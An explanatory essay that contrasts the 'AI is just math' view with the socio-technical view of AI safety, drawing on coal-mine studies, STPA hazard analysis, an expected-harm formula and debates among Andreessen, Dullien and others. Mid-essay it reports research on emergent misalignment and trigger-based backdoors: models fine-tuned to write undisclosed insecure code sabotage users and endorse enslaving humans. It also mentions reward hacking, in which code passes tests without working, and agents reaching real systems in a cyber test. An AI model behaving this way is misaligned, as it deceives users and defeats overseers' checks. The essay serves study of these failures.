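# Are AI systems mathematical objects or socio-technical systems? What each view means for safety analysis

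## What is being compared: models, products and the people around them

The AI models behind today's chatbots and image generators are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program's output resembles a body of example text or images.

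Researchers, companies and regulators all ask whether AI systems are safe, but they disagree on what they are examining. On the mathematical view, an AI model is best understood and analysed as a function computed from fixed numbers. On the socio-technical view, analysts should examine the model together with its data, the product built on it, its users, its makers and the institutions around them. The view analysts take affects what they collect. Those who take the mathematical view will want the weights and a set of test inputs, while those who take the socio-technical view will also want the product's instructions, its advertising and the complaints about it.

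### How a language model produces text

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives one output for each input. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) write out the rule for a language model in full in *Large Language Models*. The input is a text, cut into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The output is the probability, for each token in the model's vocabulary, that it comes next. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but three are enough to work through the calculation by hand.

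Suppose a model's vocabulary is "the", "dog" and "barks", and the text so far is "the". The model uses multiplication and addition to compute a score for each word from that text. The scores can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
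|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| barks | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The program then picks a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.09 gives "the", one from 0.09 to 0.76 gives "dog", and anything higher gives "barks". If the draw is 0.41, the text becomes "the dog", and the program feeds the whole text back in as the new input. This time the scores might be −1, 0 and 3, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. A second draw of 0.30 gives "barks". A real model repeats this process until it produces a special token that marks the end.

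The function itself is deterministic, so the same text and weights give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. Chance enters afterwards, when a word is drawn at random using those probabilities, and whoever runs the program decides how much of it to allow. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax sharpens or flattens the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "dog" after "the" rises from 67% to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. They can also skip the random draw and always take the most likely word. Baptista and colleagues point out that the user, rather than training, normally sets the temperature. So even in a three-word example, the text people read depends partly on a setting outside the weights.

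A working system differs from the toy mostly in how it gets from text to scores. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, which hold the weights. In most current models, these layers include a step called attention, which lets the numbers at one position in the text depend on those at other positions. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, calls the idea of next-token prediction "astonishingly simple". It gives the size of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, as 175 billion parameters (another word for weights).

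### How a diffusion model produces an image

Images need less conversion because a digital picture already consists of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). A diffusion model is a function that takes a noisy picture, the noise level and usually a written description (also turned into numbers), and returns an estimate of the noise.

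To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and adjust the model's weights so that it estimates the noise more accurately. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.8, they might multiply the brightness by 0.8, which gives 0.64, and add 0.6 times a random number. If the random number is −0.5, the noisy pixel has a brightness of 0.34. The model receives the 0.34 and has to estimate the −0.5. An estimate of −0.4 would restore the pixel to (0.34 + 0.24) ÷ 0.8, or 0.725, which is a little too dark. Training reduces the gap between the estimate and the actual random number across all the pixels in many pictures.

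Generation starts from pure noise, with no original image hidden in it. The program removes part of the estimated noise, feeds the slightly cleaner result back in, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. The picture depends on the starting noise, the description and the weights, so a different starting noise gives a different picture for the same description. The two families of model also overlap. Baptista and colleagues describe language models that work by removing noise from a whole block of text, and systems that generate images piece by piece, as language models usually generate text.

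### What training sets, and what post-training adds

Hanada compares training to fitting a straight line through points on a graph. A line has two adjustable numbers and a large model has billions, but both are fitted in broadly the same way, by defining a penalty for poor fit and then changing the numbers to lower it.

For a language model, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a training text contains "the dog barks", the penalty is 0.07, because the toy model gave "barks" a probability of 0.936. If the next word had been "the", which had a probability of 0.017, the penalty would have been 4.07. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and then takes the next batch of text. Meta's LLaMA-3 models were trained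 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. After training, developers normally don't change the weights while the model is in use.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since the data contains lists of questions. Post-training makes it answer. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies. They also collect ratings of its replies, from people or other models, and adjust the weights to make replies like the better-rated ones more probable. For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must run, an automatic test can replace the rating. All of this changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate part.

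Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that the usual methods mainly raise the chance of a useful output on the first try, and do not fundamentally widen what a model can reason about. But according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for policymakers, attributes capability gains increasingly to post-training. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model that gets a task right once in fifty attempts may have the same range as one that succeeds on the first try, yet only the second is much use to someone short of time, including someone who intends harm.

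### From model to product

Hardly anyone uses a model by itself. A company first builds a product around it, adding standing instructions that the program places before whatever the user types, tools such as web search, filters on inputs and outputs, an interface, and terms that determine who can use it. Deployment then means putting the product to use with particular people, for particular purposes and at a particular scale.

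In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed queries on certain topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5. The company's *System Card* (2026) for the successors it released in September also describes them as two configurations of one model. A study of the shared weights could establish a good deal about both products in each pair, but not how they differ.

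Developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this practice as defence-in-depth.

### Where the word "socio-technical" comes from

The idea that identical equipment can behave differently in different surroundings is older than AI. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces it to British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, was looking for ways to raise productivity without heavy spending. The newly nationalised coal industry had mechanised, but output had not kept pace, and absence averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, working in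 small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absence there was low and productivity high. In 1950 Trist proposed that researchers treat a workplace as a "socio-technical system", in which results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together.

Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study examined the damage done by a change in mining method. Miners had dug by hand in small teams on short faces. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* explains that mechanised "longwall" mining, along one very long face, broke up that social structure. A comparison of groups using the same machinery came later, in a 1963 book. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two of its chapters by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same list of jobs.

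On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for its own task. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the next shift to dig out. Work outside the production cycle took up about a third of all time at the face, and most of it was work one group had created for another. On the other face, where 41 men formed a single team, shared one pay packet and rotated through the tasks, this extra work almost disappeared. Absence there was 8.2% of possible shifts, compared with 20.0% on the conventional face. After an allowance for poorer haulage on the conventional face, the single team produced 95% of its face's potential output and the 14 groups produced 78% of theirs.

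The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces, and their conditions were similar but not identical. Trist and colleagues claimed only that it established the direction of the effect, not its size. Even so, an engineer who inspected the cutting machines on both faces would have found nothing to explain the gap.

Trist applied the term to mines, whole organisations and society at large, and thought that media could count as socio-technical systems too. Writers on AI use it in that wide sense.

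### The vocabulary of safety analysis

A safety analysis is a structured account of how a system could cause harm, how likely that is and what would prevent it. Much of the safety vocabulary used here comes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method that engineers use on aircraft and other complex systems. This section uses one of the handbook's stories to define the terms.

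A car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. People there use car ferries to reach the many islands along the coast, and a car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off. The device disabled the hire cars on board, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

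A loss is harm to something that people with a stake in the system value, such as life, property, the environment, a reputation or, in this case, a working ferry service. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. The hazard here was a hire car that would not start when its driver needed to move it, which is a nuisance in an empty car park but stops the traffic on a full car deck. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two because designers can control hazards but often not the conditions that turn them into losses. They advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. The hire company could change the device but not the sea. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the design must meet, which is that a car must still start after something else has carried it.

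Two other common terms in AI testing are capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. The anti-theft device had the capability to immobilise a car and a propensity to do so whenever the car moved with the engine off, whether a thief was towing it or a ferry was carrying it. A workshop test of whether the device could stop a car would have confirmed the capability without revealing that the device would also immobilise cars on ferries.

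With language models, the difference is often one of frequency. The toy model produces "the" after "the dog" in about 17 out of 1,000 draws. Someone who tries it ten times will probably never see this, but a company that handles a million such requests a day should expect it about 17,000 times a day. The count also depends on how often "the dog" comes up, and so on the prompt distribution, which is how often each kind of input reaches the model in a given deployment.

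### Three claims inside "it is just math"

People who call a language model "just math" may mean any of three things, and the phrase makes them easy to confuse.

People who call an AI system a mathematical object may be describing what it is made of. In that sense they are right, apart from the electronics that do the calculations. A language model computes scores, turns them into probabilities with softmax and draws a token at random, while a diffusion model repeatedly removes noise. All of these steps are arithmetic, and post-training only changes the numbers they use.

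They may instead be claiming that the arithmetic explains what the model does, and that talk of goals or character only adds confusion. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on educational testing, comes close to this when it says that web interfaces make models seem to have personalities, although a model is "still fundamentally" calculating the probability of the next token. That description is accurate, but it fits a courteous chatbot and an abusive one equally well, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. Whether a fuller mathematical account that included the weights could explain it is a harder question.

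Or they may mean that there is little to worry about, which does not follow from what a thing is made of, or even from a complete explanation of how it works. The rule inside the anti-theft device was short, and anyone could have predicted what the device would do on a moving deck, but it still brought a ferry system to a halt. A program can also be obscure and harmless, as a network that sorts photographs of cats from those of dogs usually is.

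A model can therefore consist entirely of mathematics and still behave in ways that are a cause for concern and that the mathematics of next-token prediction does not explain. Hardly anyone on the socio-technical side disputes that models consist of mathematics.

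## The claim that a model is only a function

People who agree that a model is a function can draw opposite lessons from it. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, used the claim to dismiss the fear that AI will kill people. Two years later, Thomas Dullien, a mathematician and computer security specialist, used it to state more precisely what AI safety would have to achieve. Dullien's version deserves a closer look because it can be turned into a calculation.

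### Mathematics as a reason not to worry

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) lists five risks and appeals to mathematics in answering one of them, that AI will decide to kill humanity. He argues that animals fight for survival because billions of years of evolution have primed them to, whereas AI has no such history. It is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. Because AI is not alive, he says, it has no wants or goals, and so cannot want to kill anyone. He calls the opposite belief a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong sort of thing.

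The weak step is the inference that a model has no goals because it did not evolve. This follows only if evolution is the only process that produces things that pursue ends. Training also keeps what scores well and discards the rest, and a program trained to win at chess will press towards checkmate whatever defence its opponent puts up. Andreessen could reply that the program doesn't really want the checkmate. That may be true, but the program can win without wanting to. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control.

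Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks people who predict extinction for a testable hypothesis and for a result that would prove them wrong. But his own claim doesn't meet that standard, because he names no behaviour that would show that an AI has goals.

Andreessen also changes how he describes AI. Early in the essay, he promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". Later, he describes AI as a machine no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, calls this a bait and switch. A charitable reader could take "compassionate tutor" to mean a program whose replies read as compassionate and do children good. But the same reader must then let other people use "hostile AI" for a program that does what a hostile person would do, and many of the warnings about AI depend only on that behavior.

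Versions of the argument still appeared in 2026. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) argues that people fear an AI uprising because they habitually attribute human emotions and drives to machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), stories about an AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

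### Mathematics as a way to state the problem

In *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), Dullien, who also writes as Halvar Flake, attacks the idea that a suddenly emerging superhuman AI would wipe out humanity in a few unstoppable steps. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), published on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he objects to describing large language models in human terms and proposes an alternative.

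Dullien describes a language model as "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities", or matrix multiplication with simple curved functions applied in between. Each word corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions, so a text is a path through that space, and the model extends the path one point at a time. Some paths are unwelcome, either because they imitate terrible things people have written or because the text does harm when a person or another computer system interprets it.

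On this account, safety means being able to calculate and limit the probability that a model produces such paths. Dullien would like to state with certainty how often a given model will generate an undesirable sequence.

The easy part of that calculation is finding the probability of a single reply. In the three-word model described earlier, "dog" follows "the" with a probability of 0.67 and "barks" follows "the dog" with a probability of 0.94, so the probability of getting both is the product, about 0.63. The same multiplication works for any reply from a real model. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100 possible replies of 100 tokens, a number with about 470 digits, so nobody can go through them one at a time and add up the probabilities of the bad ones.

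Sampling partly solves this problem. A tester can draw replies at random and count the bad ones. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing none in n draws is 0.999999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% at about three million draws. A tester who finds no bad replies in three million can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, at least for prompts like the ones tested. But a person or program has to judge all three million replies, and Dullien concedes that "we largely fail at describing 'undesirable' except by example". Developers show the model examples and counterexamples and hope that it generalises from them correctly. An automatic judge has the same weakness because it also learned from examples.

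A better definition would not remove the difficulty. The same list of lethal drug doses is useful to a nurse on a poisons hotline and dangerous to a suicidal teenager. Dullien's description of the unwelcome paths includes what happens when somebody interprets them, so no catalogue of bad sequences could be complete.

He also points out that for any undesirable output short enough to fit within the model's limits, someone can choose an input that maximises its probability. Asking the model to repeat a sentence word for word often works. A bound that held for every possible input would therefore be too high to be useful, so the bound has to specify which inputs people send and how often.

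### The proposal as a formula

One line can hold all of these dependencies. The formula is bookkeeping added to Dullien's proposal and does not appear in his post:

**Expected harm per day = N × Σ_x D(x) × Σ_y p(y|x) × H(x,y)**

N is the number of uses per day. The input, x, is everything the model receives, including the product's standing instructions and the conversation so far. D(x), the prompt distribution, is the share of uses that have that input. p(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to x with the output y. H(x,y) is the harm that y does in the setting where it arrives, allowing for any filter or human check that might stop it. The Σs sum over all inputs and all outputs. Dullien's measure is the special case in which N is 1 and H is 1 for an undesirable output and 0 for any other.

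Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful reply once in a million uses. The same weights would then produce 1,000 harmful replies a day at a billion uses a day, but only one every 100 days at ten thousand uses a day.

Now suppose that the average combines two different rates. The model gives a harmful reply to one in 10 million ordinary prompts, but to one in 10,000 prompts from people in acute distress. The average comes to one in a million if 0.9% of prompts are from people in distress. A companion app built on the same model might attract many more people in distress.

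| Invented deployment of one model | Uses per day | Prompts from people in distress | Harmful replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1,000,000,000 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| Small assistant, same mix of users | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| Small companion app | 10,000 | 20% | 0.2 |

The companion app has as many uses as the small assistant but produces twenty times as many harmful replies. H can affect the amount of harm as much as D does. If a clinic's staff read every reply before a patient sees it and catch nine in ten of the harmful ones, they cut the harm by 90% without changing the model.

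Only p comes from the weights, and even p depends partly on the temperature, which the operator sets. N depends on price, marketing and where the company puts the button. D depends on who uses the product and what they want, and H depends on who reads the output, who checks it and what equipment it controls. Someone who knew the weights perfectly could calculate p for any input and output and still not know whether the product would hurt one person a year or a thousand a day.

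The formula also provides the best argument for working on the model. If a developer divides p by ten for harmful replies, the harm falls by the same factor in every product built on those weights, including future ones. A change to a single app reduces harm only in that app. Even an analyst who knew N, D and H exactly could not calculate the harm without testing the model to estimate p.

This sum leaves out several things. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion can have the same expected harm as frequent minor nuisances, but few people would treat the two alike. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way at the same time, so their errors don't average out as the errors of a thousand different doctors might. Replies influence what people ask next, so a change in p can shift D. When a model acts as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, y is a long chain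 of actions whose harm is even harder to score.

### Biochemistry and weather forecasts

*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that humans are "just biochemistry" in the same sense. It argues that the "just math" claim commits the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole must share the character of its parts. A computer stores a photograph of flowers as ones and zeros, but it is still a photograph of flowers. The piece adds that, strictly speaking, an AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe, and that it affects the world once people read its outputs or a robot body carries them out.

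The comparison with biochemistry shows that being made of mathematics doesn't make AI harmless. It gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous or resembles a person, since biochemistry also describes a lettuce. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that being made of mathematics hasn't stopped AI from writing poetry or discovering drugs, and they ask sceptics where the limit lies and how they know. Anyone who claims there is a limit should be able to answer, but these questions aren't evidence about what AI will do.

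Before Dullien wrote his post, someone had already made this comparison to him, saying that a brain is "just some proteins and currents". He replies that human thought evolved over hundreds of millions of years, involves hormones and constant sensation, and remains almost entirely mysterious. He adds that it is trivial to calculate the probability that a model will produce a given sentence, but nobody can begin to do this for a person. He finds it as odd to wonder whether a model will "wake up" as to wonder whether a numerical weather simulation will.

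That may be right about consciousness, but it is less helpful for safety. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a program that simulates an insult has produced an insult, and one that simulates instructions for breaking into a bank has produced the instructions. Dullien himself says the hard part is calculating the total, so knowing the probability of a single sentence doesn't help much either.

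### Several true descriptions of one machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised the term "deepity" for sentences like "it's just math". As he explains in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), a deepity seems profound because it has two readings, one true but trivial and the other false but momentous if it were true. His example is "love is just a word", which is true of the word "love" but not of love itself. Likewise, the claim that a model consists of arithmetic is true but unremarkable, while the claim that nothing beyond the arithmetic is worth knowing would be momentous if it were true.

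Andreessen's argument fits the label better than Dullien's, since Dullien starts from the trivial reading and derives a task from it. To prove the momentous reading false, though, someone has to produce a useful description in other terms, and naming a fallacy doesn't do that.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of nature to its parts. The design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without examining its mechanism. The intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and aims and predicts that it will do whatever serves those aims. Only the intentional stance is practical against a chess program. A player can expect the program to capture an undefended queen, but confirming this by tracing the circuits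 would take far longer than the game. Dennett thought that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Many philosophers disagree, but a safety analyst can test whether the predictions come true without settling that dispute.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to make a related point about explanation. The top level explains what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because the total should not depend on the order of the items, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The next level is the procedure, such as adding the digits from the right and carrying. The lowest level is the cogs or circuits that carry out the procedure. All three accounts are true, and a shopkeeper who gets a wrong total needs to know which level the fault is on.

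A language model can be described at different levels. "It multiplies matrices" is a description near the lowest level, and "it predicts the next token" is one at the highest, though the second is incomplete after post-training. The middle level describes the procedure the model learned in training, which nobody designed and researchers have to discover.

One such discovery, about how Anthropic's model Claude writes rhymes, set off a dispute about words. Before Claude begins a line that has to rhyme with "grab it", its internal activity already represents candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activity for "rabbit" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The economist Brad DeLong responded to an account of this work in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co.* (2025), arguing that language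 models are too simple for terms such as "reasoning" and "planning". He prefers to call them kernel smoothers, after a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging known values nearby. DeLong may be right that the function belongs to the same family as kernel smoothers, but we can predict the effect of suppressing "rabbit" from the description "it plans the rhyme" and not from the name of the family.

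### Obsequious models and models that want things

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke replies to Dullien. He accepts that models are functions from text to text and that brains are far more complicated. But most people use models that have been through post-training, which he describes as narrowing the possible texts from those a human might write to those one particular personality might write. The result is consistent over hundreds of conversations. For example, he says OpenAI's GPT-4o was more "obsequious" than its o3. A purist could say instead that GPT-4o more often produced sequences that a human would read as obsequious. Goedecke thinks the longer wording adds nothing, just as people call a fictional character unpleasant without bothering to say the character "was written to act in ways that would be read as" unpleasant.

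The purist's version has the advantage that "more often" suggests counting the replies. But it still relies on a human term, because it leaves the reader to decide which replies are "obsequious", and a tester has to recognize them to count them. Dullien's "undesirable" also relies on human judgment.

Goedecke also argues that people should err on the side of empathy because they have so often been wrong about who or what has an inner life. That is a moral argument, and it doesn't depend on whether human words predict anything about models.

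The mathematician Timothy Gowers has changed his mind about whether the word "want" applies to AI. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, his main argument began from the premise that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he places most of his old objections in "layer 1", the arguments that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* quotes the definition Gowers now uses, in which a want is "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that an AI has as a result of its training, rather than a felt urge. On that definition, he puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%".

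Cheung writes Gowers's reasoning as a product of three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it can act on that want if it has it. The definition of wants makes the first probability close to 1, since even a chess program meets it. Andreessen denies that AI has desires like those of living things, but Gowers doesn't claim that it does, so they must disagree about the other two probabilities. To use invented figures, the product of those two would be 1% if each were 10%, and 25% if each were 50%.

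Cheung adds, too hastily, that a model trained with a reward wants the reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. If a model earned its rewards by writing code that passed tests, it may now behave as though its aim were to write working code or as though its aim were to pass tests. We can tell which only in a case where broken code can pass. Gowers cites incidents of roughly this kind as his evidence, including a July 2026 cyber test in which agents reached real systems.

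### A test of the word "values"

An experiment on GPT-4o comes close to directly testing whether describing a model in human terms predicts anything that a list of its outputs would not. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained the model further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without disclosing it. They removed examples with telltale comments or variable names. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try.

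On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones, so these rates do not count incoherence as misalignment.

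They also trained models on secure code. These gave almost no misaligned answers, which rules out extra training on code as the cause. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code unchanged and altered only the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. These models gave almost no misaligned answers either. They had learned to produce the same code, token for token, as the original insecure-code models, but the code amounted to sabotage only when the user had not asked for it to be insecure.

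Anyone who heard that an assistant had been secretly sabotaging its users' work would distrust it in other matters too, but would stop distrusting it on learning that the users had asked for the faulty code. Someone who knew only that certain code sequences had become more probable would have no reason to expect views on enslaving humanity. The human description therefore predicts both results better, though much of that is hindsight. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, even though most of them presumably used words like "values" every day.

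The finding has held up. An expanded version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity in an affected model that was also strong when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. The researchers located the pattern mathematically, but they needed a description in human terms, "toxic persona", to explain what it represented.

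Other results from the same experiments are a reason to be careful with the word "values". The retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about four times in five, whereas a person who believed that machines should enslave humanity would usually be more consistent. It also refused most openly harmful requests, which someone with malicious values would probably have accepted. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a certain trigger, the models gave misaligned answers with the trigger but less than 0.1% of the time without it, and most people don't use "values" to mean something that depends on one string of characters.

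### What is left of Dullien's warning

Dullien's warning should lead people to look for these oddities. Words like "values", "wants" and "deceives" lead listeners to assume a single, lasting self with feelings, whether or not the speaker intended that. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) makes a similar complaint about researchers, who call a confident error a "hallucination" and a model that gives inconsistent answers "confused". The paper argues that the research itself is narrowed by human-centred assumptions, such as that a model has to reason in natural language, or that tests built around human abilities are the right measure of what it can do.

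Cheung's workable compromise is to use human terms "weakly", to predict what a system will do, and never "strongly", as if it were human in every respect. In practice, anyone who uses such a term should be able to say which prompts they mean, what behaviour they expect and how often. "This model is deceptive" doesn't meet that standard, but "This model reports success in 3% of the coding tasks it fails" would, and Dullien would have little reason to object to it.

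Dullien's own example shows what we would lose under a complete ban. He is baffled by the statement that an AI agent could become an "insider threat" and so needs monitoring. He thinks anyone who connects a random sequence generator to a computer's command line should expect anything. But expecting anything gives the person monitoring the agent no idea where to look. The term "insider threat" suggests watching for borrowed passwords and attempts to hide activity, because disloyal employees do those things. It also suggests looking for greed and resentment, which probably wouldn't help.

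### Who gains from each vocabulary

People can gain money or status from either way of describing AI. Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Investors in AI companies stand to gain if legislators come to see AI as ordinary software. Andreessen explains AI regulation by comparing it to America's prohibition of alcohol, when sincere reformers ("Baptists") provided cover for smugglers ("bootleggers") who profited from the ban. He counts as bootleggers the AI executives who want rules that keep out competitors and the researchers whose salaries depend on alarm, but he doesn't discuss investors who would profit from an absence of rules.

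Some people benefit from describing models as minds. Goedecke notes that "AI" is far easier to sell than "language sequence prediction", which gives the labs a reason to choose evocative words. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story that the industry has imposed. Dullien also suspects self-selection, since people who believe they can build something godlike are more likely to make a career of trying. Any of this may be true of particular people, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Even Andreessen, after several paragraphs on other people's motives, grants that their arguments need an answer on the merits.

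## The claim that safety belongs to the whole system

In the expected-harm formula, only one term came from the weights. Some researchers go further and say that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, for what, and with what checks. They come to this position from different fields, including computer security, accident investigation and sociology, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. They also tend to conflate where an analyst has to look to find a danger with where somebody has to make a change to remove it.

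### An email that looks like any other

A phishing email tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person using public information. They also explain why training a model to refuse such requests won't work. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link, as honest colleagues do every day. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model.

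Suppose one in 10,000 requests to write an urgent email comes from a fraudster, who words the request just as an honest person would. A model that refuses 90% of these requests stops 90% of the fraudulent ones and 90% of the honest ones. At any refusal rate, the model turns away 9,999 honest people for every fraudster. More training can't improve this ratio, because nothing in the input distinguishes fraudsters from honest people.

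Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. They cite research in which true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise such stories for someone who planned to add the misleading context later. On biological weapons, they argue that most of a terrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could be sure that a model wouldn't help only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. But refusals would still be worth having without that certainty, for example if they stopped half of all attempts.

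Proponents of this view would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, where attackers use the model's output. A company that hosts a model can also review whole accounts. It can learn far more about a sender from 500 urgent emails to strangers than from a single email.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they treat the output of memorised copyrighted material the same way. Their original list also included intimate images of people who hadn't consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell who has consented, and they now count these images as an example of their rule. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, and that developers can try to enforce it in the model. Their argument is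 mainly about misuse, and they apply it less strongly to accidents and bias. When the concern is that people rely too much on a model's legal or medical advice, they say studying the model makes sense.

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. His question is partly different from Narayanan and Kapoor's. They ask where someone can judge whether a use is harmful, while he asks where to intervene. The ban on nudes shows that the answers can differ. The model can't determine whether a particular request is legitimate, but changing the model may still be the best remedy, because refusing all such requests sacrifices fairly little, whereas refusing to write any emails would sacrifice far too much.

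The missing context can sometimes be supplied. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, such as through their institution, because a verified affiliation is harder to fake than a story. Agents can also have more of this context. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning of AI that could research a victim, write the email, take over the account and hide the traces. A model doing all of that would have most of the missing context, unless the attacker split the work across separate sessions.

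### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers who study accidents had reached a similar position long before, and misuse had little to do with it. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander spacecraft during the descent to the planet's surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the likely sequence. The legs unfolded, as planned. This shook the footpad sensors, within design limits, and they sent the computer a brief signal, as required. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, as specified. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

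Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) draws a principle from cases like this: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Conversely, an operator who breaks the rules to prevent an explosion is unreliable but safe.

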